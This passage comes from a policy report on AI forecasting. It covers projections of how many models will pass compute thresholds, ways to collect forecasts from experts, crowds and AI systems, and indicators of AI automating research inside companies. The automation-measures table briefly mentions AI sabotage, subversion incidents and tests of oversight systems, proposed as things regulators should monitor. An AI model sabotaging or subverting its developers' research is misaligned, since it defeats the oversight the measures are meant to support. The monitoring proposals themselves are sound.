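| 2027 | 2.0 × 10^28 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 2.5 | 37 | 40 |
| 2028 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 1.3 × 10^28 | 3.1 | 47 | 48 |

Adding the 23 models that their simulation gives for the end of 2024 brings the total to 158, compared with their median of 165. The formula also explains why the count accelerates, though more slowly than compute. Each year the largest run moves further above the fixed threshold, so each year brings eight or ten more new models than the year before.

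The number 15 is far from certain, because it depends on the largest run's share of the year's training compute. Suppose developers use 10^28 FLOP for training in one year. If the largest run takes 5% of that, it uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a typical model in the top band uses about 1.6 × 10^26, and the band's 90% of the compute is enough for 57 models. If the largest run takes 50%, every model in the top band uses ten times as much compute, and the same total is enough for only six. Kumar and Manning interpret a low share as a sign that many companies are competing at the top. They expect more of this competition, so they made low shares more likely for 2025 to 2028 than in their tests on past years.

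### What the simulations gave

These are the medians, with 90% intervals in brackets, for the total number of models released by the end of each year:

| Threshold | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

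Raising a compute threshold tenfold delays growth in the number of models above it by about two years. The median projection is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2028, close to the 77 above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2026. An American rule, since withdrawn, used 10^26 FLOP, and by these figures its regulators would have faced the AI Office's workload two years later.

The totals never fall, because Kumar and Manning count releases without subtracting models that companies retire. This matters a lot for staffing. If developers withdrew every model two years after release, only the 88 models released in 2027 and 2028 would still be on the market at the end of 2028, rather than all 165.

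### Fixed and relative thresholds

A regulator could tie the threshold to the largest model so far instead of a fixed number, for example by covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. Kumar and Manning's median projection is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A threshold at about a third of the largest model's compute would cover six to eight a year, and one at about a thirtieth would cover 20 to 24. These counts stay steady as total compute grows because the number of models in each size band, measured relative to the largest model, does not depend on total compute.

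The 15 is a yearly figure and the 165 is a running total, so the fair comparison for 2028 is 15 new models with 48. The median forecast is steady, but the actual number may vary from year to year. The 90% interval for 2028 is 7 to 35, and the historical database has 7 such models in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

A relative threshold suits a regulator with a fixed number of staff. It makes less sense if a model's danger depends on its own capabilities rather than on how it compares with other models. A model that could help someone attack a hospital doesn't become safer when another company trains one twenty times as large, yet an equally capable new model would then fall below the threshold. A new model below the threshold might even be more dangerous than the models the rule used to cover, if it was trained with better algorithms.

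Applying this rule in practice also requires somebody to know how much compute the largest model used. If that model is Grok 4, the threshold, at a tenth of its compute, is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If a company has secretly trained a model with 5 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold should be ten times higher, and developers with models between the two thresholds can't tell whether the rule applies to them.

A published schedule would avoid the secrecy problem. If compute grows fourfold a year, for instance, the regulator could raise the threshold tenfold every 20 months. But this relies on an accurate growth forecast. If the largest runs grew only 2.5-fold a year, a threshold that began at a tenth of the largest model's compute would overtake the largest model within five years, and the rule would then cover no models. A fixed threshold reviewed every year or two seems safer than either approach, provided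 the reviews happen.

### Testing the forecast

Kumar and Manning tested their method by retrodiction, comparing its estimates with counts from past years. Every observed count from 2020 to 2023 fell inside the 90% interval. At the end of 2023, for example, the database had 54 models above 10^23 FLOP, and the simulated median was 54, with an interval of 36 to 128.

This is weak evidence for their intervals, although they call it considerable. They fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes all four test years, and four of the twelve checks on fixed thresholds consisted of predicting zero models at sizes nobody had yet reached. The median forecasts for relative thresholds were often poor. For both 2021 and 2022, the simulation predicted nine models within a factor of ten of the largest, about half the real numbers.

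Epoch AI ran a better test of its own projection. It fitted a simplified version to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new models would pass each of four thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by five models on average. When the fit used data only up to 2019, they were off by 8.5, which is decent for a five-year forecast that began before GPT-3. However, an error of five matters far more at a threshold that few models pass.

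Epoch AI's projection appeared in May 2025, a month after Kumar and Manning's, and starts from the other end. It forecasts the largest run from investment, chip prices and training time, then draws a forecast number of notable models from the historical spread of sizes. The counts above 10^26 FLOP are similar at first:

| Date | Epoch AI, median | Kumar and Manning, median |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 10 | 7 |
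| Start of 2027 | 30 | 24 |
| Start of 2028 | 80 | 47 |

The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it would normally be, because both rely on the same database and so share its gaps. Epoch AI's alternative scenarios also show how far off the projections could be. In the conservative scenario, companies finish the data centres they are already building, investment then stalls, and only three models a year come close to the largest. That gives about 10 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030. In the aggressive scenario, a single cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models a year come close to the largest, which gives about 80 and 528 models by the same dates.

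Actual counts can test only the first few months of the forecasts. Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025. A straight line between Kumar and Manning's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 gives 34 then, but they already knew in April that the count had reached about 30. The list has compute figures above 10^26 FLOP for only two models, and Grok 4 would make three. The median forecast for the end of 2025 is seven, though models listed without compute figures could add to the count. Without a newer count, the forecast of 77 for the end of 2026 remains untested.

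### Which assumption matters most

Kumar and Manning reran the simulation with different assumptions. These are the results for models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028:

| Assumption changed | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165 | 103–306 |
| Compute grows 3.7-fold a year | 150 | 88–268 |
| Compute grows 4.9-fold a year | 195 | 115–363 |
| All shares from 5% to 50% equally likely for the largest run | 137 | 88–287 |
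| Training takes 90% of compute, falling to 70% | 221 | 132–380 |
| Smaller models get more of the compute | 359 | 205–637 |

Kumar and Manning print the same numbers for a larger training share as for a milder shift towards smaller models, so one of the two tables must be a copying error. The numbers probably belong in the row for a larger training share, as shown here, because they start from 46 models in 2024, twice the baseline. A mild shift towards smaller models would not double the count, whereas doubling the training share would.

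The growth rate of compute has surprisingly little effect on the projected number of models. If total compute tripled in 2025 and then grows 2.6-fold a year until 2028, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 and its latest figure, training compute in 2028 would be less than a fifth of what it would be with 4.1-fold annual growth. But the total from the rough formula would fall by only about 26 models, from 165. The count depends on the logarithm of compute, so even a large error in projected compute changes it relatively little.

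The training share has a similarly small effect, so it matters little that 40% looks too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers, and that in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If 2025 was similar, final runs took less than a quarter of the total. Halving the training share in every year lowers the formula's count by about 18 models.

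The split of compute across model sizes matters more in later years. In the last row of the table, each tenfold size band gets only about four times as much total compute as the band below it, so it has about 2.5 times as many models as the band above it. This hardly changes the count in 2025, because the 10^25 FLOP threshold is still close to the size of the largest model. By 2028 the threshold is three bands below the largest model, and the extra models in those bands more than double the median. Epoch AI found much the same in its own model, where by 2030 the spread of compute across models and the total number of models matter more than investment, while chip efficiency and training time barely matter.

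Kumar and Manning tried the flatter split because the database misses many small models. Of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP, Epoch AI counted only 156 as notable, and it had compute estimates for 84 of those. Leaving out small models makes the historical split look more concentrated in large models than it was, so the baseline of 165 is probably too low.

The figure of 359 may still be wrong. A model a thousand times smaller than the largest one of 2023 cost perhaps tens of thousands of dollars to train, which a university department could afford. In 2028, a model a thousand times smaller than the largest would still take about 10^25 FLOP and cost millions. Many people who train small models today will never train one that large, so the future distribution of model sizes may be more top-heavy than a complete database of past models would suggest.

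### Planning with the forecast

This uncertainty is mostly above the median. Slower growth in compute and a smaller training share might together remove 40 or 50 models from the median, while a flatter split could add nearly 200. At the staffing example's hypothetical ratio of four models per official, the AI Office would need 90 officials by the end of 2028 under the flatter split, instead of 42. Planning only for the median would be a mistake, but so would hiring 90 people now, since the two forecasts hardly differ before 2026.

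The Office can also check which forecast is closer, and it is better placed to do so than any outside forecaster because companies give it their compute figures. Each year it could compare the number of new models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP with the number between 10^26 and 10^27. If the two numbers are about equal, the baseline fits. If the smaller models outnumber the larger ones by more than two to one, the Office should prepare for a total well above 300, or raise the threshold before the total gets that high.

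## Collecting forecasts from experts, crowds and AI systems

Forecasts of compute can draw on years of data about chips, spending and model sizes, but many questions in AI policy lack such data. One is when China will be able to build its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. If it succeeds, American export controls will become much less effective. Forecasters have no trend to extend, because only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, has ever built commercial machines of the most advanced kind, which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

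An analyst can at least start from that one precedent. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* matches China's best machines in 2025 to ASML's earlier ones. In the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology, China seems to be about where ASML was in 2007. ASML built a machine that could make 7-nanometre chips 8 years after that, and its customer TSMC was producing such chips commercially after 11. With the same delays, China would reach that point between 2033 and 2036. For extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology, the same method gives 2037 to 2039.

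The analyst then has to adjust those dates for the differences between China and ASML. China can avoid ASML's dead ends, hire its former staff and spend state money freely. But China's suppliers have less experience than ASML's, and Chinese chipmakers have been reluctant to use domestic machines. No dataset shows how many years each of these factors is worth, so the adjustment requires judgement.

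### Expert surveys

The simplest way to collect judgements is to send the same questions to many people and combine their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this since June 2025 with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in one year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, including time spent writing out reasons.

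To forecast a quantity, each person gives a middle estimate and usually 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030 and gave a 25th percentile of 9%, meaning a three in four chance that the share would be at least 9%.

Some questions have no natural measure, such as whether AI progress by 2030 will have been slow, moderate or rapid. For these, LEAP describes each scenario in detail and asks what the average panellist will say in 2030. The question can then be settled, but the experts are partly forecasting their own opinions.

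Experts can be uncertain individually, and they can also disagree with one another. Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the total variation in forecasts to uncertainty within each person and 51% to disagreement between people. A simple case shows how the two combine. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of work hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then

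total variance = average variance within each person + variance between their estimates = 25 + 25 = 50

The standard deviation of the combined forecast is about 7 points. An official who consulted only one of the two would plan for a range about 30% too narrow, and possibly centred in the wrong place. Experts can disagree very widely. A quarter of the experts expected most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 to come from drugs that AI helped discover, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

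Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts on average. An organiser therefore probably gains more from recruiting another twenty people than from getting the mix of professions exactly right.

Asking the same people a question again shows whether their opinions have changed, because a change in who is answering can't explain the difference. LEAP did this with a question about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Some individual forecasts changed by more than a full level, with about 15% of participants raising theirs by that much and 11% lowering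 theirs.

### Delphi panels

In a survey, nobody learns from anyone else. The Delphi method adds an exchange of reasons. RAND developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010). A typical panel works like this:

1. A facilitator recruits a small group of specialists and doesn't tell them who else is taking part.
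2. Each specialist gives a forecast and explains it.
3. The facilitator sends everyone the forecasts and explanations without names.
4. Each specialist revises the forecast or keeps it, and the facilitator repeats the exchange.
5. When the answers have stopped moving much, the facilitator averages them, usually giving everyone equal weight.

When participants are anonymous, a junior engineer's argument gets the same hearing as a famous professor's. OTexts' *The Delphi method* says that two or three rounds are usually enough, and that more people drop out with each one. It adds that the process is slower than a meeting, which can produce a forecast in hours.

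RAND notes that medical researchers treat the Delphi method as a gold standard for gathering expert opinion. But *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974), also published through RAND, called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged researchers to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires.

Panellists who see each other's forecasts can come to agree more without becoming more accurate. If nine of ten have read the same mistaken news story, the tenth may give up a correct forecast after seeing that the others disagree. A facilitator can check for this with little extra work by keeping the first-round forecasts and scoring them alongside the final ones.

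### Prediction polls and markets

A *prediction poll* is open to many more people. Participants give a probability and a reason, and can change their forecasts as news arrives (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2024). The platform combines the latest forecasts and later scores each person against the others on the same questions.

Before RAND closed its forecasting platform, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts there on 409 questions, or about 490 per question. Most of this work cost RAND almost nothing. The RAND Forecasting Initiative offered the most accurate forecaster each quarter a reward such as a $50 gift card, though it also paid a group of "Pro Forecasters" for ten hours of work a month. *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* reports that the Pros outperformed the wider crowd in 2024, so it may be worth paying a few people with good records even when hundreds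 will forecast for free.

Prizes can distort forecasts if only first place receives one. A forecaster who is slightly behind near the end of a season has little to lose by saying 95% when she believes 80%, because she needs a lucky result to catch up.

In a *prediction market*, people bet on whether an event will happen. Suppose a contract pays 1 euro if a bill passes and costs 30 cents. A trader who believes the bill has a 40% chance expects to make 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, and her buying pushes the price up. The current price serves as the market's probability that the bill will pass. Unlike in a poll, more confident people can have more influence by betting more, provided they have the money.

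Markets work less well for distant events. If a contract costs 90 cents and will almost certainly pay $1 in five years, a buyer earns only about 2.1% a year, which a savings account might beat. The price can therefore stay at 90 cents even if every trader believes the chance is 99%. Markets on policy also create a conflict of interest, because an official drafting a rule could bet on its contents.

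### RAND's comparison on lithography

In May 2026, RAND published *How to Forecast China's Lithography Leap*, which compares forecasts of Chinese lithography that RAND collected from a Delphi panel of experts and from the crowd on its own platform.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's crowd answered two questions about Chinese photolithography machines between 22 October and 30 November 2024. It gave a 37% chance that before 2026 a Chinese organisation would produce DUV machines able to process at least 140 wafers an hour (*Will a Chinese organization produce DUV (ArFi) photolithography machines*, 2024), and a 45% chance that before 2030 one would produce EUV machines able to process 90 wafers an hour (*Will a Chinese organization produce EUV photolithography machines*, 2024). Both speeds are about half those of ASML's latest machines, and prototypes don't count.

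ThinkTankWeekly's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the two groups named similar factors and that the Delphi group was slightly more accurate. It also says that RAND recommended training forecasters and continuing to collect data.

The difference in accuracy is very weak evidence for Delphi, because only the DUV deadline had passed when RAND published. The answer was almost certainly no, since Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 that the first Chinese machines of this type were due at chipmakers that year for testing rather than volume production. If so, the crowd's 37% gets a Brier score of 0.37² ≈ 0.14, and a panel that said 30% would have scored 0.09. But when a single event doesn't happen, the group that gave it the lower probability always scores better, whether it understood lithography better or was just more pessimistic about everything.

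The crowd was also at a disadvantage because RAND told participants in advance that it would not score these questions, which removed most of the reward for careful work. RAND made this choice because it was interested in a longer time horizon. Forecasting also closed thirteen months before the DUV deadline, so the crowd could not update its forecasts during that period.

RAND's EUV forecast looks too high. It gives a 45% chance that China will match half of ASML's speed within about five years, while AI Futures Project argues that any forecast of commercial-scale EUV production in China before 2030 needs strong justification. Commercial-scale production is a stricter milestone than RAND's, and AI Futures Project cautions that crowd forecasts on this subject are sensitive to wording, but the two views are still hard to reconcile.

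### Combining the answers

Combining several people's probabilities requires choosing a formula. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI-assisted attack on hospitals at 10%, 20% and 50%. The median is 20%, and the mean is (10 + 20 + 50) / 3 ≈ 27%.

A third option is the *geometric mean of odds*. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so the three forecasts become 1/9, 1/4 and 1. For n forecasts,

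pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

Here the product is 1/36 and its cube root is about 0.303. Converting back to a probability gives 0.303 / 1.303, or about 23%.

The choice of how to combine forecasts can change a decision. If preventing an attack costs a quarter of the damage the attack would do, the health ministry should pay for prevention when the probability is above 25%. It would pay if it used the mean, but not if it used the median or the geometric mean of odds.

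The formulas also react differently to an extreme answer:

| Three forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 50% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| 10%, 20%, 90% | 20% | 40% | 39% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 50% | 20% | 23% | 6% |

The median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest and lowest answers are. This protects it against typing errors and cranks, but it also means that one person who knows something important has little effect on the result. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to extreme answers. A single answer of 0% makes the result zero, so anyone who uses this method should set a minimum probability, such as 1%, unless the panel has a good record with rare events.

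The mean forecast's Brier score is always at least as good as the average score of the people in the group, and the improvement equals the variance of their forecasts. The three experts' forecasts above have a variance of 0.029. If the attack happens, their average score is 0.567 and the mean forecast scores 0.538. If it doesn't, the figures are 0.100 and 0.071. This is one reason crowds do well, although the best member may still score better than the mean.

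LEAP reports medians for most questions, but uses means when several answers must add up to 100%. Suppose three people estimate the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress as 70/20/10, 20/70/10 and 10/20/70. The medians are 20%, 20% and 10%, which add up to only 50%. The means are 33%, 37% and 30%.

None of these formulas accounts for whether forecasters relied on the same evidence. If two people start at 50% and each finds a separate piece of evidence that justifies 70%, the evidence together justifies about 84%, but all three formulas return 70%. That answer is right if they both read the same article. An organiser can tell these cases apart by reading the forecasters' written reasons.

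### AI forecasters

An AI forecaster is usually a program built around one or more language models. One such program, made by the company Cassi AI, was at the top of one public ranking in July 2026. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability.

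That ranking is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Software generates half of its questions from templates, using statistical series such as stock prices and economic data. The other half come from prediction markets and polls. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

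The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A test can also fail to find a difference because there is too little data. The Institute says the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that AI systems have even matched superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections deserve attention. The human forecasts date from July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving and answer newer questions. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals.

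The Institute acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable over time, and it announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. That will fix the date problem, but the objection about teams will remain unless the superforecasters can work together. A comparison with teams is more relevant to a government deciding whether to hire a team or buy software.

The other objection is that AI systems may be copying the market. ForecastBench shows forecasters a market price for each market question, and Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on a forum, calculated what copying would earn. On the benchmark's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. These were the scores on market questions in August 2026:

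| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own AI models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown, which is ten days old | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day forecasts are due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 AI forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price they saw, so they would have done better by copying it. Cassi's system scored above the superforecasters, but copying can't explain that result, because the superforecasters saw prices too, and some mentioned them in their written reasons.

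It is less clear whether Cassi's system beats the market. No forecaster clearly did after Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters both did, and Dominus considers it fair to skip the correction for them because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument is sound for the superforecasters, who were the standard of comparison from the start. It is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out for doing well on the same leaderboard, where luck may have helped.

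Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a 100% probability of a rate cut, while the market's probability was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% rather than 92% improves a Brier score by only 0.0064, so this example shows little about skill.

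The scores without a market price matter more for policy work because few markets cover questions such as whether the AI Office will order a company to withdraw a model. The models in that test were the benchmark's own and lacked the search tools of the best systems, so 51.5 underestimates how well a good AI forecaster would do. But a high rank on questions that come with a market price is weak evidence of skill on questions that don't.

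Metaculus compares people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time, which avoids the problem of the old baseline. Its spring 2026 tournament ran from January to April, with 173 bots and 297 scored questions. According to Metaculus, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 1.25 points per question, but the gap was not statistically significant (p = 0.247). The professionals had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Most of that lead had gone by spring 2026, though Good Judgment cites the professionals' large leads in the Metaculus tournaments.

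AI systems have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In August 2026 they held five of the top ten places in the summer edition, including first, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters, and he compares such contests to exhibition matches.

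He attributes the change to AI's ability to do the tedious work that people skip. He writes that a language model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel. It can still fail to open some web pages, misapply probability or give too much weight to its own reasoning.

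### Choosing a method

The effort figures in this table are partly assumed. The survey figure is LEAP's 339 experts multiplied by 44 minutes. For the poll, we assumed ten paid forecasters working ten hours a month, and for the Delphi, fifteen people spending an hour on each of three rounds.

| Method | Best suited to | Effort | Time to an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | Long-range questions where the spread of opinion matters | About 250 hours per wave | Weeks |
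| Delphi panel | Technical or confidential questions that few people understand | 45 hours, plus a facilitator | One to three months |
| Prediction poll | Events within a year or two, with clear resolution criteria and frequent news | 100 hours a month | Days, then continuous updates |
| Prediction market | Prominent events that people already bet on | Almost none if a market exists | Immediate |
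| AI forecaster | Large numbers of questions that public information can answer | Software fees and a reviewer's time | An hour or less |

Suppose the AI Office has until Friday to estimate how likely a bill that would change its powers is to pass this year. It should look for a prediction market price and run two or three AI forecasters, then have someone who knows the parliament read the AI forecasters' reasons. With three months and a larger budget, it could pay a small group of people with good forecasting records to estimate the bill's chances and update their estimates every week. Members should discuss the question, since teamwork seems to help, but each should write down a probability before the discussion starts.

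If a company has told the Office about an unreleased model in confidence, the Office can't describe the model in a public poll or enter details about it into an outside company's AI system. It can instead use a Delphi panel of its own staff, which is slower but can draw on everything the Office knows.

For questions about the 2030s, an expert survey is the best of these options, mainly because it shows how much informed people disagree. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so the organisers should add some questions that resolve within a year. An AI forecaster could answer the same questions for very little money, which would give the Office its own record of whether the experts or the AI did better on the subjects it cares about.

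## Forecasting what AI companies will do

AI companies are harder to forecast from outside than parliaments are. Some of a company's employees may already know the answer but not be free to share it, whereas anyone who follows a parliament closely knows almost as much about a bill's chances as its members do. Outsiders have more information on some questions about companies than on others.

| Behaviour | What is public | What is hidden | Where a forecast can start |
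|---|---|---|---|
| Spending and growth | Capital spending in company accounts, data centres under construction, valuations | How much computing power goes to research | The company's own growth in recent years |
| Use of AI in its own research | Figures the company chooses to publish | Everything it measures but doesn't publish | A trend that is only months long |
| Safety commitments | Safety frameworks and their revisions | Most internal test results, exceptions and near misses | How often companies have rewritten their frameworks |

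### Spending and growth

Spending is the easiest of these to forecast, because companies pay for data centres long before they use them. The base rate is the company's own recent growth. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's compute spending was tripling each year. At the rate chips are improving, tripling the budget buys roughly 4.5 times as much compute. A forecaster could start from threefold growth in spending for 2027 and lower it somewhat, since OpenAI cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips.

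A trend of a few months is a much worse guide. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI programs that write code and run experiments with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher's daily use, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, rose from more than $600 in mid-August 2026 to $2,400 by October. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, fits a trend to this growth. Another year of monthly doubling would bring the median researcher to nearly $10 million a day, so growth has to slow, but the data aren't enough to predict when. October's median was 62% above September's, which may be an early sign of slowing.

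The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its expert panel, LEAP, about investment in the panel's fourth wave, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives these central forecasts from the median expert:

| Quantity | Starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres (about 100 megawatts each) | 36 gigawatts in 2024 | 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030 |
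| Value of top AI companies per employee | $14.2 million in late 2025 | $20 million by the end of 2030, $32 million by the end of 2040 |
| Share of new hires at 15 top technology companies with up to one year's experience | 7% | 7.8% by the end of 2040 |
| Three companies with five or fewer staff each report a value of $10 billion | None | 5% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2032 |

Superforecasters expected 86 gigawatts and the public 83, so the groups hardly disagreed. But growth from 36 to 92 gigawatts in six years is only 17% a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Part of the gap exists because newer chips do more work per watt and hyperscale data centres also run ordinary cloud services. Still, anyone who expects chip sales to keep growing at close to that pace should probably forecast more than 92 gigawatts.

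The forecasts of company value were uncertain even for the next year. The median expert gave a 25% chance that value per employee would be at least $21 million in 2026, more than the central forecast for 2030. Some panellists blamed AI for the low share of beginners in hiring, which was 15% in 2019 and 2023, and others blamed the wider economy. A forecaster who used junior hiring as an indicator of automation would have to separate the effect of AI from that of the economy.

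### How much of the research AI does

If AI systems take over the work of improving AI, progress could become much faster than regulators are used to. To gauge how close this is, the same LEAP wave asked experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the forecast. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because 33% is five problems out of 15 and the leading earlier models had solved three between them. But the forecast was still clearly too low, as forecasts of AI companies' revenue have also tended to be.

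Regulators need to know what AI does inside the companies, but benchmarks measure what it can do on a test. OpenAI has published two reports on its use inside the company, and the September one counts 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every day a human researcher works. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how long agents run, which is 24.8 hours for each eight-hour human day. Four agents that each run for six hours add the same amount to the total whether their experiments succeed or fail.

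The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, came out on 18 November. It estimates how often agents finish a task without human help, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports:

| Tasks that would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

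The rate also depends on the kind of work. From August to mid-October it was 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% figure as agents failing 75% of such tasks. This overstates how often they fail, because the 75% would also include tasks where an agent succeeded after one correction from a researcher. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention.

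Converting these rates to odds before projecting them keeps the forecast below 100%. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the odds rose from 0.30 to 0.85 in seven months, or 2.85-fold. Another seven months at that pace gives odds of 2.4, so agents would complete about 71% of these tasks unaided in May 2027. The same calculation gives 66% for the longer tasks. With only two data points, the 90% interval for the 71% forecast should be wide, perhaps 50% to 85%. The question also needs a rule for how it resolves if OpenAI stops publishing the number, since OpenAI has given no date for its next update.

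### Fourteen measures of automation

A single success rate can't show whether people still understand and control AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures that would cover more aspects of automation. It rates how feasible each would be to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Who could collect it | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
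|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Which research AI could take over | Companies, outside testers | High | Low |
| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Whether people still add anything | Companies, outside researchers | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of oversight systems | Whether the company would notice sabotage by an AI | Companies | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
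| Misalignment evaluations | How much oversight models need | Companies, outside testers | High | Low to moderate |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of performance | How fast AI is improving | Companies, outside researchers | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Whether AI speeds up safety work as much as other work | Companies, with outside survey designers | High | Low |
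| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Who really decides what to train and release | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Low to moderate | High |
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people do research or supervise AI | Companies, with outside software | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-produced work | Whether human review is keeping up | Companies | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
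| Subversion incidents | How often AI works against real research | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people, and how many are left to oversee it | Companies, or outsiders using public profiles | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute among activities | Whether more of it goes to AI workers inside the company | Companies, with rough outside estimates | Moderate to high | High |
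| Capital's share of research spending | Whether computers are replacing labour | Companies, reporting to governments in confidence | High | Moderate |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much the company trusts AI to act alone | Companies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Capital's share is the easiest to calculate:

capital share = research spending on compute / total research spending × 100

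A company that spends $6 billion on compute for research and $4 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 60%. If AI agents replace $1 billion of that $4 billion and cost another $1 billion in compute, the share rises to 70%. If instead chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, the share rises to 69%. A forecaster who saw only the capital share could easily mistake a rise in chip prices for automation.

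Data on how researchers spend their time would help distinguish the effects of automation from those of higher chip prices. Automation gives researchers a reason to switch from writing code to reviewing code that AI wrote, but higher chip prices don't. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend interpreting the measures together. They are especially worried about a company where AI plays a larger part in important decisions while defects in its work increase.

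Headcount is a limited measure of how much AI has automated research. A company may hire more researchers as AI improves, because each one becomes more productive while some essential task still needs a person. If AI then learned that task, research could speed up dramatically while most of the measures barely changed. Many of the measures also record automation only after it has happened, so a regulator who waits for them to reach alarming levels may have little time left to act.

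### Comparing one company with another

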